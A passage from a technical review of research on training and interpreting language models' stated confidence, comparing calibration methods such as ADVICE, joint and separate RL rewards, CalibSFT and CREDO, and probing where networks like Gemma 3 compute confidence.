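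They also tested whether learning one way of reporting confidence improves another. In their second task, a model sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to get right and then answers both. Training on these comparisons did not improve the AUROC of the model's written confidence figures on any of three unfamiliar tests (for example, 0.71 before and 0.69 after on medical questions). Training on written figures did little to improve its comparisons. Compared with single-task training, training on both tasks raised the AUROC of the written figures on the unfamiliar tests from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama.

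Steyvers and colleagues infer that the models learned two separate routines instead of drawing on one shared signal of uncertainty. The results fit this view, but the order of the steps in each task could also explain them. The model writes its confidence figure after its answer, but in the comparison task it must choose between two questions before answering either. If training taught the model to judge an answer it had just written, that skill would help little with comparisons. There was also some transfer between the tasks, as training on comparisons raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's written figures on MMLU-Pro from 0.52 to 0.60.

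### Confidence that ignores the answer

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue that the confidence ordinary models express hardly depends on their answers. For each question, they sampled up to 30 answers from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B, placed each one in the model's reply and recorded the model's probabilities for the possible confidence levels. Most pairs of these distributions were nearly identical, so replacing one answer with another barely changed the model's confidence. An analysis of the network's attention also suggested that the expressed confidence depended more on the question than on the answer.

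Scores crowded near the top of the scale could produce the same result, since a model that always writes "9" out of 9 does so whatever its answer. Ignoring the answer also can't be the whole problem, because a model that judged only the difficulty of the question could still give higher confidence to questions it tends to get right, which would raise its AUROC above 0.5. Before training, the models Seo and colleagues tested on MMLU had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52, so their confidence was barely informative about the questions either.

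To make confidence depend on the answer, Seo and colleagues trained on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Their loss has four parts:

- The first makes the right answer more likely, in order to preserve the model's ability to answer.
- The second pushes the two confidence distributions apart.
- The third requires average confidence to be higher for the right answer by a set margin.
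- The fourth pushes the two averages to add up to 100%, as 85% and 15% do.

The fourth part prevents the model from giving high confidence to both answers, but it isn't a rule of probability. If a question has three equally plausible answers, two of them should get 33% each.

The table compares this method with ConfTuner on MMLU after training on TriviaQA alone.

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, ConfTuner | ECE, ADVICE | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, ConfTuner | AUROC, ADVICE |
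|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.269 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.582 | 0.692 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.708 | 0.627 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.757 | 0.659 |

ADVICE had the lower ECE with all three models, but ConfTuner separated right answers from wrong ones better with two of them. Training can therefore make confidence informative without explicitly contrasting right and wrong answers. Seo and colleagues report that their training didn't reduce accuracy. This is weak evidence that confidence can be trained independently of answers, because part of the loss trained the model to give correct answers.

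### Doubt during and after reasoning

A model can also express doubt before it reaches an answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares doubt expressed during reasoning with a confidence score given at the end. It uses reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples, but the comparison shows how the timing of a confidence report affects the answers.

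The final score was one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, the same reward Damani and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

To express doubt during reasoning, the model learned to write a special marker when it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected reward when p is below about 57%. The model was also more likely to use the marker when its answer was wrong, and the share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59%.

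Average accuracy over six question sets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. This looks like a large improvement in the answers, but the grader marked only the final answer line, and the share of replies with such a line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by that share gives about 30% before training and 29% after. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from finishing replies in the required format. (The replies that were already complete may have been to easier questions, so some real improvement is possible.)

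Training the model to produce the marker also changed activity in the network's later layers considerably, whereas training it to give a final score left that activity mostly unchanged. Unlike a score at the end, a marker can influence the answer in the same reply.

### What trained confidence follows

Before training, the confidence percentages written by the ten models that Yax and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, confidence measured by the probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics that were not in the training set. Because the two figures use different measures, a probe trained on the unmodified network would have been needed to show how much of the rise required the adapter.

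Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the trained confidence followed output consistency relative to accuracy. Yax and colleagues calculated consistency from how concentrated the model's probabilities were. On medical questions from new topics, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On new arithmetic questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. These questions were easy multiplications, very similar to the easy additions and harder multiplications in the training set. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency.

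Consistency is usually a good guide to whether an answer is right, because a competent model tends to be right when it strongly favours one answer, but it fails when the model strongly favours a wrong one. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its output consistency is about 0.88 on the scale that Yax and colleagues use. The model will answer correctly 97% of the time if the favoured option is right and 1% of the time if it is wrong, but a confidence figure that follows consistency will be the same in both cases. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

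Some training targets can't teach a model to recognise errors it makes consistently. Steyvers and colleagues used about the same confidence target whenever all ten sampled answers to a question matched, whether the shared answer was right or wrong. Seo and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired the right answers with wrong ones from random samples. A model could do well on those pairs by giving lower confidence to answers it was unlikely to produce. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, trained stated confidence to match token probability, but this was ineffective on some models. Even where it works, the model will be overconfident on consistent errors, because those answers have high token probability.

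Better targets alone don't stop models from being confident in errors they make consistently. Yax and colleagues penalised this confidence by setting the target close to zero when a model consistently chose a wrong option. Early in training, the models learned to match their confidence to their consistency. With more training on science and medicine, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. Their experiments used fairly small models that answered without written reasoning, and a model that checks its work might notice some of these errors.

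They also considered whether the probe was only picking up the answer probabilities that form at the end of the network. When they moved it to the middle, confidence still followed consistency, but on arithmetic it no longer followed accuracy much better than consistency. The ability to predict accuracy on familiar kinds of question therefore seems to depend on later layers. Yax and colleagues compare this ability to that of an outside observer who has seen how the model performs on similar questions. To catch consistent errors this way, a developer would need graded questions close to the ones users will ask, since even training on 18 medical specialties didn't teach the models to recognise such errors in ophthalmology, physiology and dermatology.

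## Reinforcement learning with joint and separate rewards for confidence

Supervised fine-tuning can start from finished answers and train only the confidence that follows them. Reinforcement learning usually improves the answers at the same time, so it has no fixed set of answers to preserve. To test for independence, researchers compare a training run that rewards only correct answers with one that adds a reward for confidence. If the confidence reward doesn't interfere, both models should reach the same accuracy. These experiments use equal accuracy, the loosest standard for unchanged answers.

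### One reward for the whole output

Damani and colleagues applied joint training to the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a numerical confidence. It earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and the Brier score of its confidence is subtracted in either case. They trained the model with GRPO but did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that Bereket and Leskovec found to cause overconfidence.

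The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. To make some questions uncertain, the researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They tested the model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar tests that included trivia, science and mathematics.

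| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness, then masked confidence training | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
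| Joint | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The masked run started from the correctness-only model and rewarded only the analysis and the confidence figure.

With joint training, the model answered nine fewer of 1,000 HotpotQA questions correctly, well within the margin of error of about three percentage points. Its ECE was less than a tenth as large. In the same comparison on another model, OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was 61.3% against 61.7%.

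The classifier, which leaves the answers unchanged, did almost as well as joint training on HotpotQA but worse on the unfamiliar tests (AUROC 0.58 against 0.68). Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers can reuse what it computed while solving the problem, and that its judgement becomes more robust because its answers keep changing during training. However, joint training's advantage depended on the training data. When they trained on mathematics problems instead, both methods reached an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, but the classifier had the better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

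Joint training on HotpotQA also raised accuracy on the unfamiliar tests, from 53.9% to 56.2%. Nearly all of this gain came from the two mathematics tests, where the jointly trained model scored six to seven points higher. It may have done better simply because it reasoned for longer. Even when the researchers told it to leave out the analysis, its replies on the unfamiliar tests averaged 179 tokens, compared with 142 for the correctness-only model. The confidence reward may therefore have improved the answers, as confidence labels did in Jang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

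Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. Leaving out the analysis raised the jointly trained model's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding one to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Calibration was still uneven across the unfamiliar tests. Both models got about 91% of CommonsenseQA right, and a model that always states confidence between 85% and 100% looks well calibrated on a test that easy. The correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.09 there, compared with 0.30 for the jointly trained model.

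One variant did make the answers less accurate. Before joint training on mathematics, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, along with DeepSeek-R1's analyses of their weak points. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar tests was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% with the correctness reward alone. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from how the model had learned to format answers during mathematics training.

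### A reward for each part

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its extended reasoning mode off. The model wrote eight outputs for each problem. Each output had an answer block with the reasoning and answer, followed by a special marker and a confidence block with a number between 0 and 1. Masks applied each reward's advantage only to the corresponding block.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right, so the group's accuracy is 25%. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between this accuracy and the answer's own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong), which gives 62.5% for a right answer and 12.5% for a wrong one. The model's reward is higher the closer its stated confidence is to the target.

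The table below shows the advantages when seven outputs state 95% and one wrong output states 40%. The last column uses Damani and colleagues' combined reward, and all three columns include GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Output | Answer advantage | Confidence advantage | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% (two outputs) | +1.73 | +1.22 | +1.65 |
| Wrong, 95% (five outputs) | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
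| Wrong, 40% (one output) | −0.58 | +1.42 | +0.22 |

Separate training makes the wrong answer in the bottom row less likely and its 40% figure more likely. Joint training makes the whole output slightly more likely, including the faulty reasoning, because the output's reward is above the group average. Right answers still get a much larger advantage, so joint training favours them over many samples, but some individual updates make a wrong answer more likely.

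Ma and colleagues first measured confidence during ordinary RLVR, with no confidence reward. The model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This was probably token probability, because the overconfidence scores reported with it, 0.312 and 0.362, are the same as the paper's overall scores for token probability. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, while accuracy rose by 11 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose from about 90% to about 95%.

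They then compared the methods on five mathematics tests listed in a table: MATH-500, two years of AIME and two years of AMC, which is easier than AIME. (One caption gives the number of tests as six.) Average accuracy was 60.4% with the correctness reward alone, 56.5% with joint training and 60.8% with separate training. Calibration differed much less, with an average ECE of 0.139 for joint training and 0.128 for separate training. In this comparison, separate training therefore did more to preserve accuracy than to improve calibration. Replies were about as long with separate training (1,292 tokens) as with the correctness reward alone (1,300 tokens), so the confidence reward didn't lengthen the reasoning.

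Removing the separation in an ablation cut accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. Joining the rewards can't be the whole reason for the higher ECE, because training with Damani and colleagues' joint reward gave an ECE of 0.139 on the same tests. The difference may be due to the choice of target, half of which is the group's success rate. A reward based on this rate conflicts with accuracy when it acts on an overconfident model's answers. The ablation is good evidence that this reward needs masks, but weaker evidence against joint training in general.

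Another ablation raises doubts about how well the masks work. When Ma and colleagues dropped the group's accuracy from the confidence target and used only the answer's own outcome, answer accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%. The target affects only the reward for the confidence block, so changing it could not affect accuracy if confidence were trained completely independently of the answers. The two-point difference on these tests may be noise, but interference through shared weights could also explain it.

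### Why the accuracy results disagree

Two later papers retrained both methods on Qwen3-8B, which makes it easier to find the source of the disagreement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also proposes a preparatory stage called CalibSFT. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran each method with three random seeds. All results in the table except the first are for Qwen3-8B.

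| Source and tests | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, joint | Accuracy, separate | ECE, joint | ECE, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Ma and colleagues, three coding tests | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| CalibSFT paper, eight mathematics tests | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.145 | 0.122 |
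| Fan and colleagues, seven mathematics tests | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, four coding tests | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.075 | 0.153 |

The base model doesn't explain the disagreement. Damani and colleagues also tried joint training with Qwen3-8B and again lost only 0.9 points on HotpotQA. That was an easy test of interference because the correctness reward had raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 11 in Ma and colleagues' experiment, so there was little improvement to disrupt. But the CalibSFT paper used the same model and training problems as Ma and colleagues, and joint training came out slightly ahead there.

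Difficulty is a more plausible factor, since the combined reward gives the model the least incentive to solve problems where it expects to fail. Ma and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Joint training lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on MATH-500, where the model got about 90% right, and by 9.7 points on the 2024 AIME, from 42.5% to 32.8%. Three quarters of the average loss on the five tests came from the two AIME sets. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 2024 loss amounts to about three of them. Ma and colleagues sampled each test four times, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few problems.

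Small tests can't explain all of the loss, though. When Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the MATH test was 36.3% with the correctness reward alone and 28.8% with joint training. Fan and colleagues found losses of 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.8 in coding, each a little under two standard errors.

The results may also depend on who ran the comparisons. Ma and colleagues list one set of training settings for all methods, and it differs from the one Damani and colleagues chose for joint training. Ma and colleagues sampled eight outputs per question instead of 32 and asked for a confidence figure straight after the answer, without the analysis. Fan and colleagues have a stake in separate training because their own method builds on it. This is less of a concern for the CalibSFT paper, because its preparatory stage works with either method.

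One setting that could matter is the division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues left out. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, seven of them at 90% confidence and one at 80%. A correctness-only reward is zero for every output, so the model learns nothing from the group. With the joint reward, the 80% output scores slightly higher than the others. Its advantage is 0.15 without the division and 2.65 with it. The division therefore lets a small difference in confidence reinforce a wrong answer as strongly as a correctness-only reward would reinforce a single right answer among eight. The division could do the most damage on problems that the model almost never solves. It isn't a complete explanation, because the CalibSFT paper describes the same division and found no loss.

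The prompt also affects accuracy. The 60.4% in Ma and colleagues' comparison is for a model asked only to answer. When they also asked it for a confidence figure, it scored 57.4%, just 0.9 points above joint training. But separately trained models also wrote confidence figures and scored 60.8%, so writing a figure doesn't have to lower accuracy if the model has been trained to do it.

These experiments suggest that joint training can lower accuracy by a few points on hard problems, but that careful implementation can prevent this. Separate training is safer for accuracy, which stayed within two points of the correctness-only result in every row, but it doesn't reliably give better calibration than joint training. Fan and colleagues found that joint training had a clearly lower ECE in both mathematics and coding, while separate training had the better AUROC only in mathematics.

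### Reinforcing figures the model rarely writes

Both methods learn only from confidence figures that the model writes during training. The CalibSFT paper sampled ten outputs per question from three open models before any reinforcement learning, and found that fewer than 5% of the figures were below 50%. The figures were just as concentrated when the answers were wrong.

The paper derives how much this slows learning. The gradient for the logit of figure i is πᵢ(uᵢ − J), where πᵢ is the probability that the model writes that figure, uᵢ is the figure's expected reward and J is the average reward. For example, if an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.99 and "40%" with probability 0.01, the gradient towards "40%" under the Brier score is about 0.003. If the model wrote the two figures equally often, the gradient would be about 0.076, or 25 times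 larger. A model can therefore get stuck on figures that are far too high, even though the reward clearly favours lower ones.

After joint training, Qwen3-8B still wrote mostly high confidence figures. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. CalibSFT's fine-tuning stage is meant to widen the range of figures the model writes. The base model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets the same kind of mixed target that Ma and colleagues use. Since 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model trains on the whole range. They train the model on the confidence figures for all answers but on the reasoning only for correct ones, so it learns from the low confidence attached to its mistakes without learning to imitate them.

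With this preparation, joint training's ECE on the eight mathematics tests fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863. With separate training, ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.104 and AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.851. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points with joint training and by 0.2 with separate training. CalibSFT isn't designed to make confidence independent of answers, since it trains right answers and confidence together. But its results suggest that some failures to train confidence come from a lack of varied confidence figures rather than a conflict with the answers.

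*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, found the same obstacle in token probabilities. The study defines confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision, such as an option letter or "safe". When the researchers sampled three Qwen3 models 64 times per question, this probability was above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of outputs, depending on the model and dataset. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no moderately confident outputs to favour.

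They also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on the correct decisions. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B began with an accuracy of 80.5% and an ECE of 0.168. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 81.3% and lowered ECE to 0.060, while RLVR raised accuracy to 83.8% and lowered ECE to 0.148. The comparison changes both the training method and the way the model responds, because the fine-tuned model gave its decision directly while the RLVR model reasoned first. Reasoning first tends to inflate the probability of the final token.

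Yaldiz and colleagues therefore add a term to reinforcement learning that adjusts the probability of the decision token directly. They report that this keeps RLVR's accuracy and lowers ECE by up to 9 points. The added term can't make confidence independent of the answers, because the model draws its answer from the same probability that the term adjusts. If training lowers the probability of "safe" from 99% to 80%, a model that samples at temperature one will contradict its reasoning more often. With greedy decoding, the answer stays the same as long as "safe" remains the most likely token.

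### Scoring confidence against other questions

The methods so far compare confidence with the outcome of the same question. But Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that users often need a ranking of answers that lets them accept as many as possible while keeping errors below a limit. For example, a company may tolerate a 5% error rate and have a person handle the questions whose answers it doesn't accept.

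The method pools 384 answers to different questions and sorts them by stated confidence. For each error limit, it finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted answers stay within the limit. A right answer then earns a reward if its confidence is above the threshold and a penalty if it is below, and the reverse holds for a wrong answer. The size of the reward grows with the distance from the threshold. Two further rewards encourage the model to use varied confidence figures, such as 87% instead of always 80% or 90%.

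Rodriguez and Rohrbach used Damani and colleagues' mathematics setup to measure the share of answers a user could accept with at most 5% errors. Their method raised this share from 0.8% with ordinary joint training to 42.4%. The share can drop sharply when many answers have the same confidence. If a model gives its highest confidence, 90%, to half of its answers and 6% of those are wrong, a user who wants at most 5% errors can't accept any of them. Part of the improvement therefore comes from more finely graded confidence figures. The area under the curve of error rate against the share of answers accepted, which is less sensitive to ties at the highest confidence, fell from 19.3 to 12.5 (lower is better).

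The threshold reward wouldn't produce calibrated confidence figures by itself. With a fixed threshold, the expected reward is highest at 100% confidence if an answer is more likely right than wrong, and at 0% if it is more likely wrong. The method is meant to prevent this polarisation, so the rewards for variety have to counteract it. Without the reward that spreads figures over the whole scale, the share of acceptable answers fell from 42.4% to 20.1%.

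These rewards are summed into a single score for the whole output, so this is still joint training. The method didn't reduce accuracy on the mathematics tests, which was 73.1% both with and without the new rewards, compared with 70.3% when only correctness was rewarded. On unfamiliar tests, however, accuracy was 53.6% with the new rewards and 56.6% with ordinary joint training. The method changes the meaning of a confidence figure from the chance that an answer is right to the answer's rank among others, but it isn't designed to isolate that figure from the answers.

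### Using confidence to train the answers

Fan and colleagues deliberately use the link between confidence and answers. Their method, CREDO, starts from separate training but replaces the written figure. After the answer and an analysis of its weak points, the program reads the logits of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. If these are z_H and z_L, the confidence is

c = 1/(1 + e^(−(z_H − z_L))).

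A logit difference of 2 gives a confidence c of 88%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Because c is a smooth function of the network's weights, training can compute exactly how each weight should change to bring c closer to its target. With a written figure, the algorithm has to try different figures and see which get higher rewards. The readout can also take any value, while the written figures in all the other runs clustered on fewer than ten effective levels. However, the model no longer states its confidence in words, so a user needs access to the logits to see it.

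Writing confidence as a single number loses some information. Fan and colleagues took models trained with other methods and replaced the sampled number with the average over the digits the model might have written. AUROC improved in every case, rising from 0.775 to 0.864 for the correctness-only model in mathematics.

CREDO then uses confidence in training the answers. For each output, it computes the gap between the confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. At 90% confidence, the gap is 0.9 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a right one. Outputs with larger gaps than the group average get more weight in the update to the answer block, on the theory that the model can learn more from surprising results. Removing the weighting lowered accuracy in mathematics from 75.3% to 72.1%. It also raised ECE from 0.094 to 0.122, even though the weighting acts only on the answers.

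Another of their ablations is more relevant to independence. The analysis comes after the answer, so it can't influence the answer in the same output. Yet when Fan and colleagues removed the analysis from training, accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.3% to 70.9%. When they kept it but gave it no reward of its own, accuracy fell to 69.6%. Calibration barely changed in either case. These ablations used one random seed, and accuracy in the main comparison had a standard error of about one point, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. Training on the analysis most likely affects the answers through shared weights, which masks don't separate. Fan and colleagues conclude that confidence and answers are "not independent" in their method.

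## Where confidence is computed inside the network

Training experiments compare a model's outputs, so they can't show whether its answers and its stated confidence come from the same internal signal. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network while it runs.

A language model processes text one layer at a time. Each token has its own activity, a list of thousands of numbers that every layer updates. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs transform each token's activity separately. After the last layer, the activity at the newest token is converted into the logits for the next token. Researchers can therefore locate a signal by its token and layer.

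Studies of where a network computes confidence mostly use four methods. Probing trains a small predictor on the network's activity at some token and layer, to test whether a quantity can be read from it. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activity while the model runs, to see how the output changes. Patching copies activity from one run into another, to test whether a behaviour carries over to the second run. Ablation replaces activity with an uninformative average, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Probing can find information that the network never uses, so claims about causes need one of the other three methods.

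### Confidence forms just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues investigated when Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, computes the confidence it states. They collected its answers to trivia questions, then showed it each question again with its own answer, followed by a line break and a request. The request told the model to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without giving any reasoning. A token can't receive information from later tokens, so the activity at the line break can't depend on the request. If the model computes its confidence only when asked, changing that activity should have little effect on the phrase it chooses.

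The researchers built a steering vector from the difference in average activity between the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were right, so the vector couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence. The effect was large, and strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon just before the model's reply, but only in later layers, around 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

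Patching gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average, stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original layer 25 activity at the line break alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. The recovery was partial, so the line break is probably not the only route by which the answer affects stated confidence.

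The activity at the line break could still represent the content of the answer instead of confidence in it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied the activity between unrelated questions. Copying it from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and copying it in the other direction raised the stated confidence. Both changes were larger than those caused by swapping activity between answers with similar confidence.

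They also blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question or the answer changed the stated confidence in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed it in about 21% of cases, but only with a short prompt. The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, and the information can probably reach the colon through those instead.

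They conclude that the model computes confidence automatically once the answer is complete, and retrieves it when asked. The evidence for retrieval is strong, but it is less certain that the computation is automatic. The prompt begins by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, which may encourage it to evaluate the answer when it might not do so in an ordinary conversation.

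The line break played the same role in Qwen2.5-7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning first, patching at the line break still worked but ablating it had no effect. Information about confidence built up through the written reasoning and peaked at its last token, so the model could apparently retrieve it from the reasoning instead.

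### More than token probability

Steering, patching and ablation at the colon before the answer all left stated confidence unchanged. The activity there produces the logits for the answer's first token, so this colon is a good place to test the first-order account, which holds that stated confidence is a readout of the signal that chose the answer.

This is evidence against a simple readout, but it has two limits. First, the interventions could not have changed the answer, which was already in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence and answers stay separate while the model is still answering. Second, the colon produces only the first token of the answer. In a longer answer, each token helps produce the next, and the researchers steered at only the first of these tokens, which had no effect, and the last, which changed confidence.

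Kumaran and colleagues then measured how well token probability explained stated confidence. Six measures based on the log probabilities of the answer's tokens (the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, first and last values) together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activity at the line break explained a further 38%. Some of the variation that token probability missed was consistent between runs, because confidence stated in one run explained 40% of the variance in confidence stated about the same answers in another.

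The extra 38% may not be related to correctness. A model could state higher confidence on familiar topics or for common names, which would add to the variance a probe explains even if it were unrelated to whether the answer was right. On these questions, mean token log-probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). The experiment is evidence that confidence is computed separately, but it doesn't show whether stated confidence carries separate information about correctness.

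In a companion paper on error detection, Kumaran and colleagues had models check their own answers and then try to correct the ones they thought were wrong. Stated confidence predicted error detection far better than token probability did, and activity at the line break improved the prediction further. This activity also predicted which errors the model could correct, which no measure based on the model's outputs could do. When the researchers corrupted the answer and then restored the activity at the line break, error detection recovered.

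The most relevant result here is that a model's ability to fix an error depends on whether it knows the right answer, not on how boldly it tends to express itself. The network's activity after it answers therefore seems to contain useful information that its stated confidence leaves out. If so, training could improve stated confidence by using an evaluation the network already makes.

### Components that raise confidence

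A separate evaluation can still produce confidence that is much too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that inflate confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a second turn, rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and left the rest of the text unchanged. They then took the logits from just before the model wrote its confidence figure and subtracted the average for low figures, such as 10, from the average for high figures, such as 90. Changes in this difference correlated with changes in the figure the model wrote, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama on one question set.

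To find the components that produce confidence, they used only wrong answers where replacing the model's answer with the correct one sharply lowered its confidence. This drop occurs because a model that firmly believes a mistake will doubt the true answer. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the drop. The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough on their own to reproduce about 70% or more of the model's preference for high confidence figures. Cutting them removed 74% to 79% of that preference. In Qwen, the main components were nearly all MLPs in the last third of the network, and eight of the top ten for one question set were also in the top ten for the other two.

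Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components express confidence in the answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, Qwen answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the true answer, "politician", with "priest", which is plausible but wrong, and with "board game", which makes no sense. Over many such questions, confidence fell by about as much whichever kind of replacement they used. The logit difference dropped by an average of 8.5 with the true answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase of similar length.

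This conclusion holds only for the selected cases. For some other wrong answers, substituting the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. The study therefore identifies a source of overconfidence but doesn't show that the models' confidence is generally insensitive to truth.

### Lower calibration error can mean less information

Zhao and colleagues next changed the activity of the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence. The answers were already in the conversation, so they stayed the same. In the steering runs, the researchers took the average difference between activity with the model's wrong answer and activity with the true one, then subtracted a multiple of it. In the ablation runs, they replaced the activity with its average from conversations containing true answers. The table shows results on PopQA,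 a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity.

| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
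| Llama-3.2-3B | Ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Ablation almost eliminated Llama's expected calibration error (ECE), but the Brier scores suggest it did so by making confidence nearly the same for every answer. The Brier score is roughly a calibration error plus a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, minus a term that measures how well confidence separates answers with different success rates. When steering strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell but the Brier score got worse. Accuracy was fixed, so the last term must have shrunk, which means confidence had become less informative.

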